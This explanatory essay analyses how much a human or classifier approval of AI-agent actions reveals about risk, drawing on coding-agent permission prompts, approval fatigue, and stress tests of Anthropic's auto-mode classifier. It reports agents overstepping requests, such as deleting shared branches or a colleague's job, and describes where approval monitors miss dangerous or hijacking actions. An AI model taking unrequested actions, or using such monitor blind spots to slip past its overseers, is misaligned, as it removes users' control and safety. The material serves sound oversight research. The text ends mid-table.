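# When human approval of AI actions carries information about actual risk

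## What an approval can reveal about risk, and how to measure it

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards on automated systems. A machine proposes an action or reaches a decision, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Programmers approve commands from coding agents (AI programs that edit files and run software), doctors accept or reject an AI's reading of a scan, and officials sign findings that a computer produced. OpenAI's agent Operator asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and Amazon's agent platform has a similar step, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The safeguard works only if people approve bad actions less often than good ones, which isn't guaranteed and can't be established just by observing their choices.

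A programmer's coding agent asks permission to run `git reset --hard`, a command that returns a project to an earlier saved state. The command can erase the programmer's recent work if no other copy exists, but little is at risk if there is a copy on a server. The text of the command is the same in both cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes a reset of this kind among 125 agent actions, along with others that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the computer can fetch again. If the programmer approves the reset, how much should that lower our estimate of the chance that it was a mistake?

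Some terms first. An approval, or sign-off, is a person's decision to let a proposed action or a machine's decision take effect. The reviewer is the person who has to approve or refuse. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The rest takes three rates:

- *e*, the **error rate**: the share of proposed actions that are wrong or harmful before anyone reviews them.
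- *d*, the **detection rate**: the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses or corrects.
- *f*, the **false objection rate**: the share of sound actions that the reviewer refuses or changes.

### From three rates to the value of a yes

The reviewer approves a wrong action with probability 1 − *d* and a sound one with probability 1 − *f*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of an approval:

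likelihood ratio = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

If a reviewer approves wrong and sound actions equally often, the ratio of the approval rate for wrong actions to the rate for sound ones is 1, and an approval carries no information. Approvals are informative when the ratio is clearly below 1. A ratio above 1 means that the reviewer approves wrong actions more often than sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved action is wrong are the odds before review, *e*/(1 − *e*), times this ratio, where *e* is the probability that an action is wrong before review.

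Most people find a percentage easier to use than odds. Approved wrong actions make up a share *e*(1 − *d*) of everything proposed, and approved sound ones a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). So the remaining error rate, meaning the share of approved actions that are wrong, is

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The denominator is the approval rate, the share of all proposed actions that the reviewer approves. Multiplied out, it is *e* − *ed* + 1 − *f* − *e* + *ef*, which simplifies to

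approval rate = 1 − *f* − *e*(*d* − *f*)

When *d* equals *f*, the last term vanishes and the approval rate stays at 1 − *f*, even if the system's error rate rises from 2% to 50%. The remaining error rate is still *e*, so the review does not reduce it. When *d* is larger than *f*, each extra percentage point of errors lowers the approval rate by *d* − *f* points, as long as the reviewer's habits stay the same.

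Studies often don't measure everything needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered an agent's permission prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions in those prompts, so 1 − *d* was 40.3%. Without the approval rate for legitimate actions, we can't calculate the ratio. We know only that it is at least 0.40 and gets closer to 1 the more legitimate requests people also turned down.

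### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

In an invented example, a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewer X refuses 3% of all actions at random, so X refuses 3% of the wrong ones (*d*) and 3% of the sound ones (*f*). Reviewer Y reads the requests and refuses 80% of the wrong ones and 1.4% of the sound ones.

| Of 10,000 actions, 200 of them wrong | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
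|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 9,700 | 9,703 |
| Wrong actions among the approvals | 194 | 40 |
| Refusals | 300 | 297 |
| Wrong actions among the refusals | 6 | 160 |
| Remaining error rate | 2% | about 0.4% |
| Chance that a refused action is wrong | 2% | about 54% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1 | 0.20 |

Y's approvals are five times safer than X's, and X might as well be rejecting 3% of actions at random, yet the two look interchangeable on a dashboard of approval rates. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove whether a reviewer is careful or careless. It may only mean that the system is usually right.

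If the system then deteriorates until 20% of its actions are wrong, X still approves 97%, and 20% of those approvals are wrong. Y's approval rate drops to about 83%, which somebody might notice, and about 4.8% of Y's approvals are wrong. An approval from Y is now more than ten times as likely to be a mistake, although Y hasn't changed. So even with a good reviewer, the risk in an approval depends on how reliable the system is. Y's refusals are now right about 93% of the time, up from 54%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the same effect for software that detects AI-written essays, where the chance that a flagged essay is machine-written rises from about 16% to 95% purely because such essays have become more common.

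In one common situation, a high approval rate proves that the reviewer is missing errors. This happens when the error rate is known to exceed the refusal rate. Suppose an outside source puts the error rate, *e*, at 20% and the reviewer refuses only 3% of cases. Even if every refusal was of a wrong action, the reviewer would have caught only 3 out of every 20 errors. In general, the detection rate can't exceed the refusal rate divided by *e*, which is 15% here, and at least 17.5% of the approved actions must be wrong. Calculating these limits requires knowing *e*, but not how diligent the reviewer is.

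A low approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer can tell risky actions from safe ones either. A reviewer who rejects half of all actions at random looks strict, but their approvals have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and so carry no information about risk. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or correct a model's outputs alongside qualitative case reviews, and warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

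### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

Reviewers can let errors through because they can't tell a bad action from a good one, or because they suspect a problem and approve anyway. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these two causes with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on noisy evidence. The idea of treating a human monitor as a signal detector goes back at least to Sorkin and Woods (1985), as *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) notes. Langer and colleagues apply it to AI oversight and count both unfair and inaccurate outputs as errors.

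The model goes like this. Each proposed action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is off. Wrong actions produce more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two distributions, in units of their spread. The *criterion* is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in terms of objections come out as

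sensitivity: *d′* = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. (The *d′*, "d-prime", is traditional notation. It isn't the detection rate *d*.) A positive *c* means a reviewer who is slow to object.

Reviewer X has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 1.88, while Reviewer Y has a sensitivity of about 3.0 and a criterion of 0.68. Telling X to "be more careful" might lower the threshold, but X would then refuse 10% of actions at random instead of 3%, and the approvals would still carry no information about risk. If the same instruction moved Y's threshold to the midpoint without changing sensitivity, Y would catch about 94% of the errors and also refuse about 6.4% of the sound actions. If 2% of proposed actions are errors, the error rate among approved actions would fall from 0.4% to about 0.14%, while the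 share of refusals that are justified would fall from 54% to about 23%. Whether that trade is worth it depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary delay, which signal detection theory does not determine.

A detection rate alone can make a reviewer look much better than they are. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When their own answer differed from the AI's, people rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time, the same detection rate as Reviewer Y's, but they also rejected its correct advice 66% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is therefore 0.20/0.34, or 0.59, and the sensitivity is roughly 0.4. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much, and they mostly kept their own answers.

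The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. A classic definition describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". On that definition, it can lower sensitivity, when a reviewer stops looking for evidence, or make the criterion too high, when a reviewer sees the evidence but defers to the machine. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* discusses it alongside *algorithm aversion*, the preference for human predictions even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate, and notes that no general estimate exists of how reliable human overseers are. The ten datasets support this to some extent, because they show that "people over-trust machines" is too simple as a default assumption and that one has to measure the reviewers in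 question.

Sensitivity isn't a fixed trait of a person either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the `git reset` example, a screen that shows only the command doesn't meet the first precondition, because even an attentive programmer can't tell from the command whether a copy of the work exists.

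How much an approval reveals also depends on the reviewer's effort, which in turn depends on how reliable they think the machine is. Lijo models checking as a search in which a longer look finds more errors but takes more time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes if it slips through. Then checking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Below that rate, a sensible reviewer approves everything without checking, so the approvals carry no information. Above it, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to bring the errors that slip through down to 0.85%, whatever the machine's original error rate. A reviewer who thinks the machine is ten times more reliable than it is won't check until the true error rate passes 8.5%.

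This is a model, and Lijo tested it on AI reviewers, not people. When he told the AI reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. In the formulas above, *d* and *f* can therefore change when *e* changes, or when reviewers hear that it has. A detection rate measured on last year's system may not hold for a new version with a better reputation.

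### Finding out which actions were wrong

Computing any of these rates requires both the approvals and ground truth, which is knowledge from a source other than the reviewer about whether an action was wrong.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor substitute for measuring how many defects they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their detection of defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, so counting clicks or minutes can't measure oversight either.

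Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found something similar with 48 participants (30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students). The participants classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI whose accuracy the experimenters lowered in steps from 90% to zero. In the last block, where the AI was wrong on every recording, participants disagreed with it 58% of the time and accepted its answer the other 42%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the experimenters asked explicitly about changes. So participants overrode many of the AI's errors even though most had not noticed that it had broken down.

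A second person's approval is not ground truth either. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when AI agents judge items through a shared representation, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents there are. The theorem is about AI agents, but two people who look at the same uninformative screen are in much the same position, and their agreement is mainly evidence that the screen affects them alike.

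That leaves four real sources, and each one measures something different.

**Planted errors** are wrong items that someone deliberately slips into the reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. They measure the detection rate directly, without the long wait for real errors. At a 2% error rate, seeing 100 natural errors takes about 5,000 items, while an organisation can plant 100 in a week. Airports do this routinely on their X-ray screens. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a version called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information. It also suggests logging every override and the reasons for it. The measured detection rate will be too high if real errors are subtler than the planted ones, or if reviewers learn to spot the plants. Planted errors also can't measure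 *f*, which requires items known to be sound.

**Later re-review.** A second person examines a sample of decisions, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided and with more time or better information. Sampling 20 refusals from each of the two invented reviewers would be enough to distinguish them, since about 11 of Y's would turn out justified and probably none or one of X's. But refusals can't show how many errors got through. Chang and Zhang derive the corresponding limit for a screening system in which an expert judges only what the agents pass along. If Y's refusals are treated as the passed-along items, their formula allows Y's detection rate to be anywhere between 1.6% and 100%. Without further assumptions, only a random sample of the *approved* actions can narrow that range.

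Such samples have to be large when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 audited items in a row without a failure. By the same formula, showing that Y's remaining error rate is below 0.5% takes 598 items without a failure. Because Y's true rate is 0.41%, a sample of that size would be free of errors only about one time in twelve. In practice, an auditor would take a larger sample and allow for a few errors.

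**Outcomes.** Sometimes later events show whether a judgment was right: the work disappears, or the patient turns out to have the disease. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep records of such outcomes for the output of AI systems that do research and development. For each output, they would note whether a human reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to surface. Companies may send their riskiest outputs to human review, so the reviewed outputs could show more defects than the unreviewed ones even if the review is excellent. Assigning review at random would fix that. A harder problem, which also affects studies of judges and pretrial risk scores, is that a refused action never happens and so has no outcome. Outcomes can give the remaining error rate, but on their own they give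 neither *d* nor *f*.

**Appeals.** People affected by a wrong decision, such as an insurance denial, may contest it and prompt a second review. Appeals take little effort to collect as evidence, but they are badly skewed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not file because they don't know the procedure exists or fear it will count against them. People also have little reason to appeal errors in their own favour. A small number of appeals is therefore compatible with any error rate.

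All four depend on people agreeing on what "wrong" means. Turan doubts that they can for agent actions. He had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label his 125 actions. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Overall agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Personas are a weak stand-in for people, and Turan exempts fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as bank fraud, but the worry is fair. Langer and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can measure how well reviewers detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. The rates *d* and *f* depend on how error is defined, so two organisations with different definitions will get different numbers from the same reviewer. The detection rate also doesn't account for severity, so a reviewer who catches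 95 typos and misses five deleted databases scores 95%. Gaube and colleagues would instead judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

### Approvals that only assign responsibility

An approval also records who made the decision. When *d* equals *f*, it does only that, because it carries no information about risk.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known description of this arrangement. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system produces it, sometimes without anyone intending it.

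Her cases concern operators, but they also apply to people who click "approve". In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank's reading, which misled them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that Volvo's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software drove the car.

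The nearest human doesn't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Reviewers who will have to answer for a bad approval may read requests more closely, which is useful where closer reading would help. But fear of blame can also shift only the reviewer's criterion, so that they object to more of everything without getting any better at picking out the errors. Accountability also can't help if the necessary information isn't on the screen or the reviewer has no real power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent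 harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human to a decision process doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use one to deflect accountability for what the system decides (EDPS, 2025).

Both kinds of approval can occur in the same process. The ICO gives the example of recruitment in which a hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while a manager rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. Both files record a human decision. To find out whether the rejections are informative, someone would have to assess a random sample of low-scoring candidates properly, without looking at their scores.

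## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes a programmer's request, proposes an action such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), reads the result and proposes the next action. A permission prompt pauses the loop and shows the proposed action, which goes ahead only if the programmer approves it. A request to run `git reset --hard` is a typical example. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

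Many of the actions worth refusing are well-meant but go too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Neither command looks malicious. To refuse either one for the right reason, a reviewer has to compare it with the user's request and know what it would affect.

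Auto mode hands this job to a second language model, the classifier. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, since programmers can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode asks the person to step in.

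Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and interactive sessions in general now start in it. Before a `git reset --hard`, the classifier also receives the project's current status, which is some evidence of what the reset would destroy.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic justified the switch partly with an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it couldn't cause damage. The classifier then judged the same commands.

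The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, and subtraction gives the remaining cells:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

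Together, the testers and the classifier caught fewer commands than two unrelated checks would have. If the testers had done as well on the 116 commands that the classifier let through as they did overall, they would have refused about 16 of them. They refused 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

The likelihood ratio also depends on *f*, the false objection rate, which the experiment doesn't give for the testers. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and if nearly all prompts concern safe commands, 3% is a rough value for *f*. The ratio is then 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous before review, about 0.89 in 1,000 approved commands are dangerous.

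The two inputs come from different groups of people, testers in a study and users at work, so the ratio's second decimal place means little. The conclusion is more reliable, because the ratio would still be 0.86 if the testers had never refused a safe command, and every safe command they did refuse moves it closer to 1.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which the average doesn't show. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny as a reviewer answers more requests is called approval fatigue. With *f* held at 3%, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.98.

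The experiment doesn't report whether the testers also refused fewer safe commands as the session went on, so we can't tell whether tired testers stopped noticing danger or just became less willing to object. If they could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before and were only less willing to object, they would have refused about 0.5% of safe commands late in the session, and the ratio would be about 0.95. Even then, an approval after 50 prompts would be almost no evidence that the command is safe.

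### Ninety-seven percent of prompts, 61% of plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. The high rate alone can't show this, because the careful reviewer and the random reviewer in the previous section's example both approved 97%.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything it proposes. This is much weaker evidence that they read plans carefully and commands carelessly, because a rejection rate also depends on how often there is something to reject. Plans go wrong in ordinary ways, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a different approach. Suppose a user pays equal attention to plans and commands, rejecting 90% of bad proposals and 1.5% of good ones in both cases.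 If 40% of plans and 2% of commands are bad, this user rejects 37% of the plans and about 3% of the commands, close to what Anthropic observed. But the planted commands make this explanation hard to believe, because people who caught 90% of bad commands wouldn't have approved 910 of the 1,053 planted ones.

Developers' self-reports are consistent with a gap between the two kinds of review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was taking the wrong approach (65%), which a plan can reveal before any work starts. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review,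 compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. However, people who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of what changed) approved fewer destructive commands and fewer requests to read secrets without close review. These findings are self-reported and don't measure errors caught, but they make it hard to assume that careful programmers are also careful approvers.

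The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules are very broad. A rule that lets any Python program run, for example, in practice permits anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. An action approved in advance by a rule formally has a person's approval, but nobody has looked at it.

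These habits also make the 97% harder to interpret, because the count no longer includes the most impatient users or some of the most routine commands.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic collected real user sessions for its other comparison. Its safety pipeline had flagged them all for review, and they came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A seven on the ten-point severity scale is roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

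That result looks serious for manual approval, because each harmful action in those sessions had got past either a person or a rule that a person had written. But it's a poor basis for ranking the two modes, because users weren't randomly assigned to them. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, perhaps because they run longer and contain more actions, then auto mode produces serious harm in a larger share of all sessions, despite its lower percentage among flagged ones. Anthropic's account doesn't give the two flagging rates.

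### How far to trust the experiment

The company that ran the experiment sells the product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

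The bigger doubt is about the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A programmer with unsaved work at stake might well read more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and had no work deadline pushing them to click faster. I would guess that having nothing to lose matters more, and that 13.6% is therefore too low for people guarding their own work, but nobody has measured by how much.

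People can do better than this under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94.1% of the actions that the task required, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43. The participants, who weren't programmers, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. Each action was described in plain language, which probably helped, as did the fact that overreach was common.

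The type of error also mattered. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. There is therefore no single rate at which people detect errors, and the 13.6% figure applies to command-line prompts with one rare danger among them.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although it has just published a human detection rate of 13.6%. The advice makes sense if those users read far more carefully than the testers did. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The experiment didn't measure such people, so the advice rests on a plausible but untested belief about them.

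### Outside tests of the classifier

The classifier's 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. If that rate still held in August, the classifier's approval had a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 for the planted commands, compared with 0.89 for a tester's approval.

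Auto mode did much worse on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent or the risk wasn't. Many of the agent's 253 resulting changes went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 81.0% of those through. This was partly because more than a third of all the changes were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. But of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier approved 70.3% of the bad ones and 68.1% of the good ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Its approvals on these tasks therefore carried almost no information about whether an action was bad. Ji and colleagues built the tasks as a stress test and don't regard the result as contradicting Anthropic's figures from ordinary use.

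In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode in the official program, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent, so they tested the design more than Anthropic's product. Across 682 tasks with a hidden hazard, 14.8% ended in harm. The same agent caused harm in 19.7% when it ran with no approval step, though in a different test program. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without any approval. Each of these tasks also had a safe version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe versions.

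A human or machine approver who sees only the text of the command can't tell such pairs apart. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the approving model a report of what the command had done in a trial run, the share of tasks that ended in harm inside Claude Code fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the model blocked 2.0% of the twins.

Two outside companies have also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through instructions hidden in content the models read. This second result is weak evidence about the approval step, because even with approvals switched off, only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models.

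### Why people approve

People can approve a request because they have judged its risk or for reasons unrelated to risk. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

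Some of practitioners' reasons for approving an action would make the approval informative about risk. They consider whether the action fits the task, how much it could affect and whether they can undo it. Among them, 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests, and 63.6% look harder when a request is unexpected. Most are also more willing to approve when the agent works in an isolated environment, which is a sound reason too because a bad command can do less damage there.

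The other reasons are unrelated to the action being approved. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver. Yet another objected that answering a prompt every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. People who approve for these reasons approve good and bad commands alike. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

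The share of people who say they read carefully (47.7%) is far higher than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused (13.6%). The two studies had different participants, and people tend to overrate their own diligence, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Someone can also read a command carefully and still not see what it would do. One interviewee approved an action, then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

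### When more review lets more through

If each prompt wears the reviewer down a little, a prompt about a harmless action has a cost, which falls on whatever comes later in the queue. Turan simulates this with the 125 agent actions described in the previous section. A program scores each action for risk, lets the low scores run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

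*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests up to which the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum, *r*<sub>min</sub>, which Turan sets at 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th request and then misses four out of five dangerous actions.

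With that capacity, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy in the simulation sends 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches enough of the others to more than make up for it. For a reviewer who can handle 50 requests before tiring, the best share to send rises to 72%.

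Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve, which he assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. Language models scored the difficult actions for risk and also served as the three reviewers who labelled the set, while Turan's own labels determined which actions counted as dangerous. His simulated reviewer starts the day making no mistakes, so real results would be worse at every setting.

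Results from Anthropic's human testers allow a rough check of the idea. Assume that the prompts themselves cause the decline, and that detection falls from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays there. Removing one prompt at the start of a long session moves every later prompt forward one place. The resulting small gains in detection add up to 12 percentage points, the full drop from 17% to 5%. In exchange, the reviewer loses a 17% chance of refusing the removed action if it is dangerous. Removing the prompt therefore lowers overall risk when that action is less than about 70% as risky (12/17) as the average action later in the queue. Many routine commands must easily meet that condition, so Turan's conclusion holds in a weaker form. But even perfect rationing of prompts could only keep these reviewers near their starting level, where they approve 83% of the dangerous commands.

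Cutting the number of prompts also doesn't guarantee that people read the remaining ones more closely. In the experiment with the simulated assistant, a second group of participants answered only 10 prompts, because a model had already let 8 harmless actions through. Those 10 included all 7 overreaching actions. This group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out fatigue that sets in after more prompts.

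## One request shown through four approval screens

A permission prompt usually describes a single step, but whether that step is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. Sending the file would break the user's instructions because it contains data the auditor wasn't supposed to get, even though the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is a permitted recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

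Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to define a *cumulative* violation, which people can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. A *local* violation is visible in the request itself, for instance when the user has ruled out the recipient.

If the prompt looks the same whether `report.csv` holds totals or raw rows, even a careful reader's approval carries no information about which the file contains.

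### Four screens, twelve decisions

To find out how much the display matters, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and had each of them approve or deny 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe. The requests came from email and calendar work, shared documents and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. Each participant used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

- **Short description:** an ordinary prompt that briefly describes the action.
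- **Exact arguments:** the same, plus the details of the call, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** all of that, plus the user's original instructions and everything the agent has done, in time order.
- **Consequence:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around what the action would bring about.

For the invoices, the consequence screen shows the user's restriction verbatim at the top. Directly above the buttons, it shows a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction. It also highlights the steps behind the statement, which the reviewer can open.

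| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
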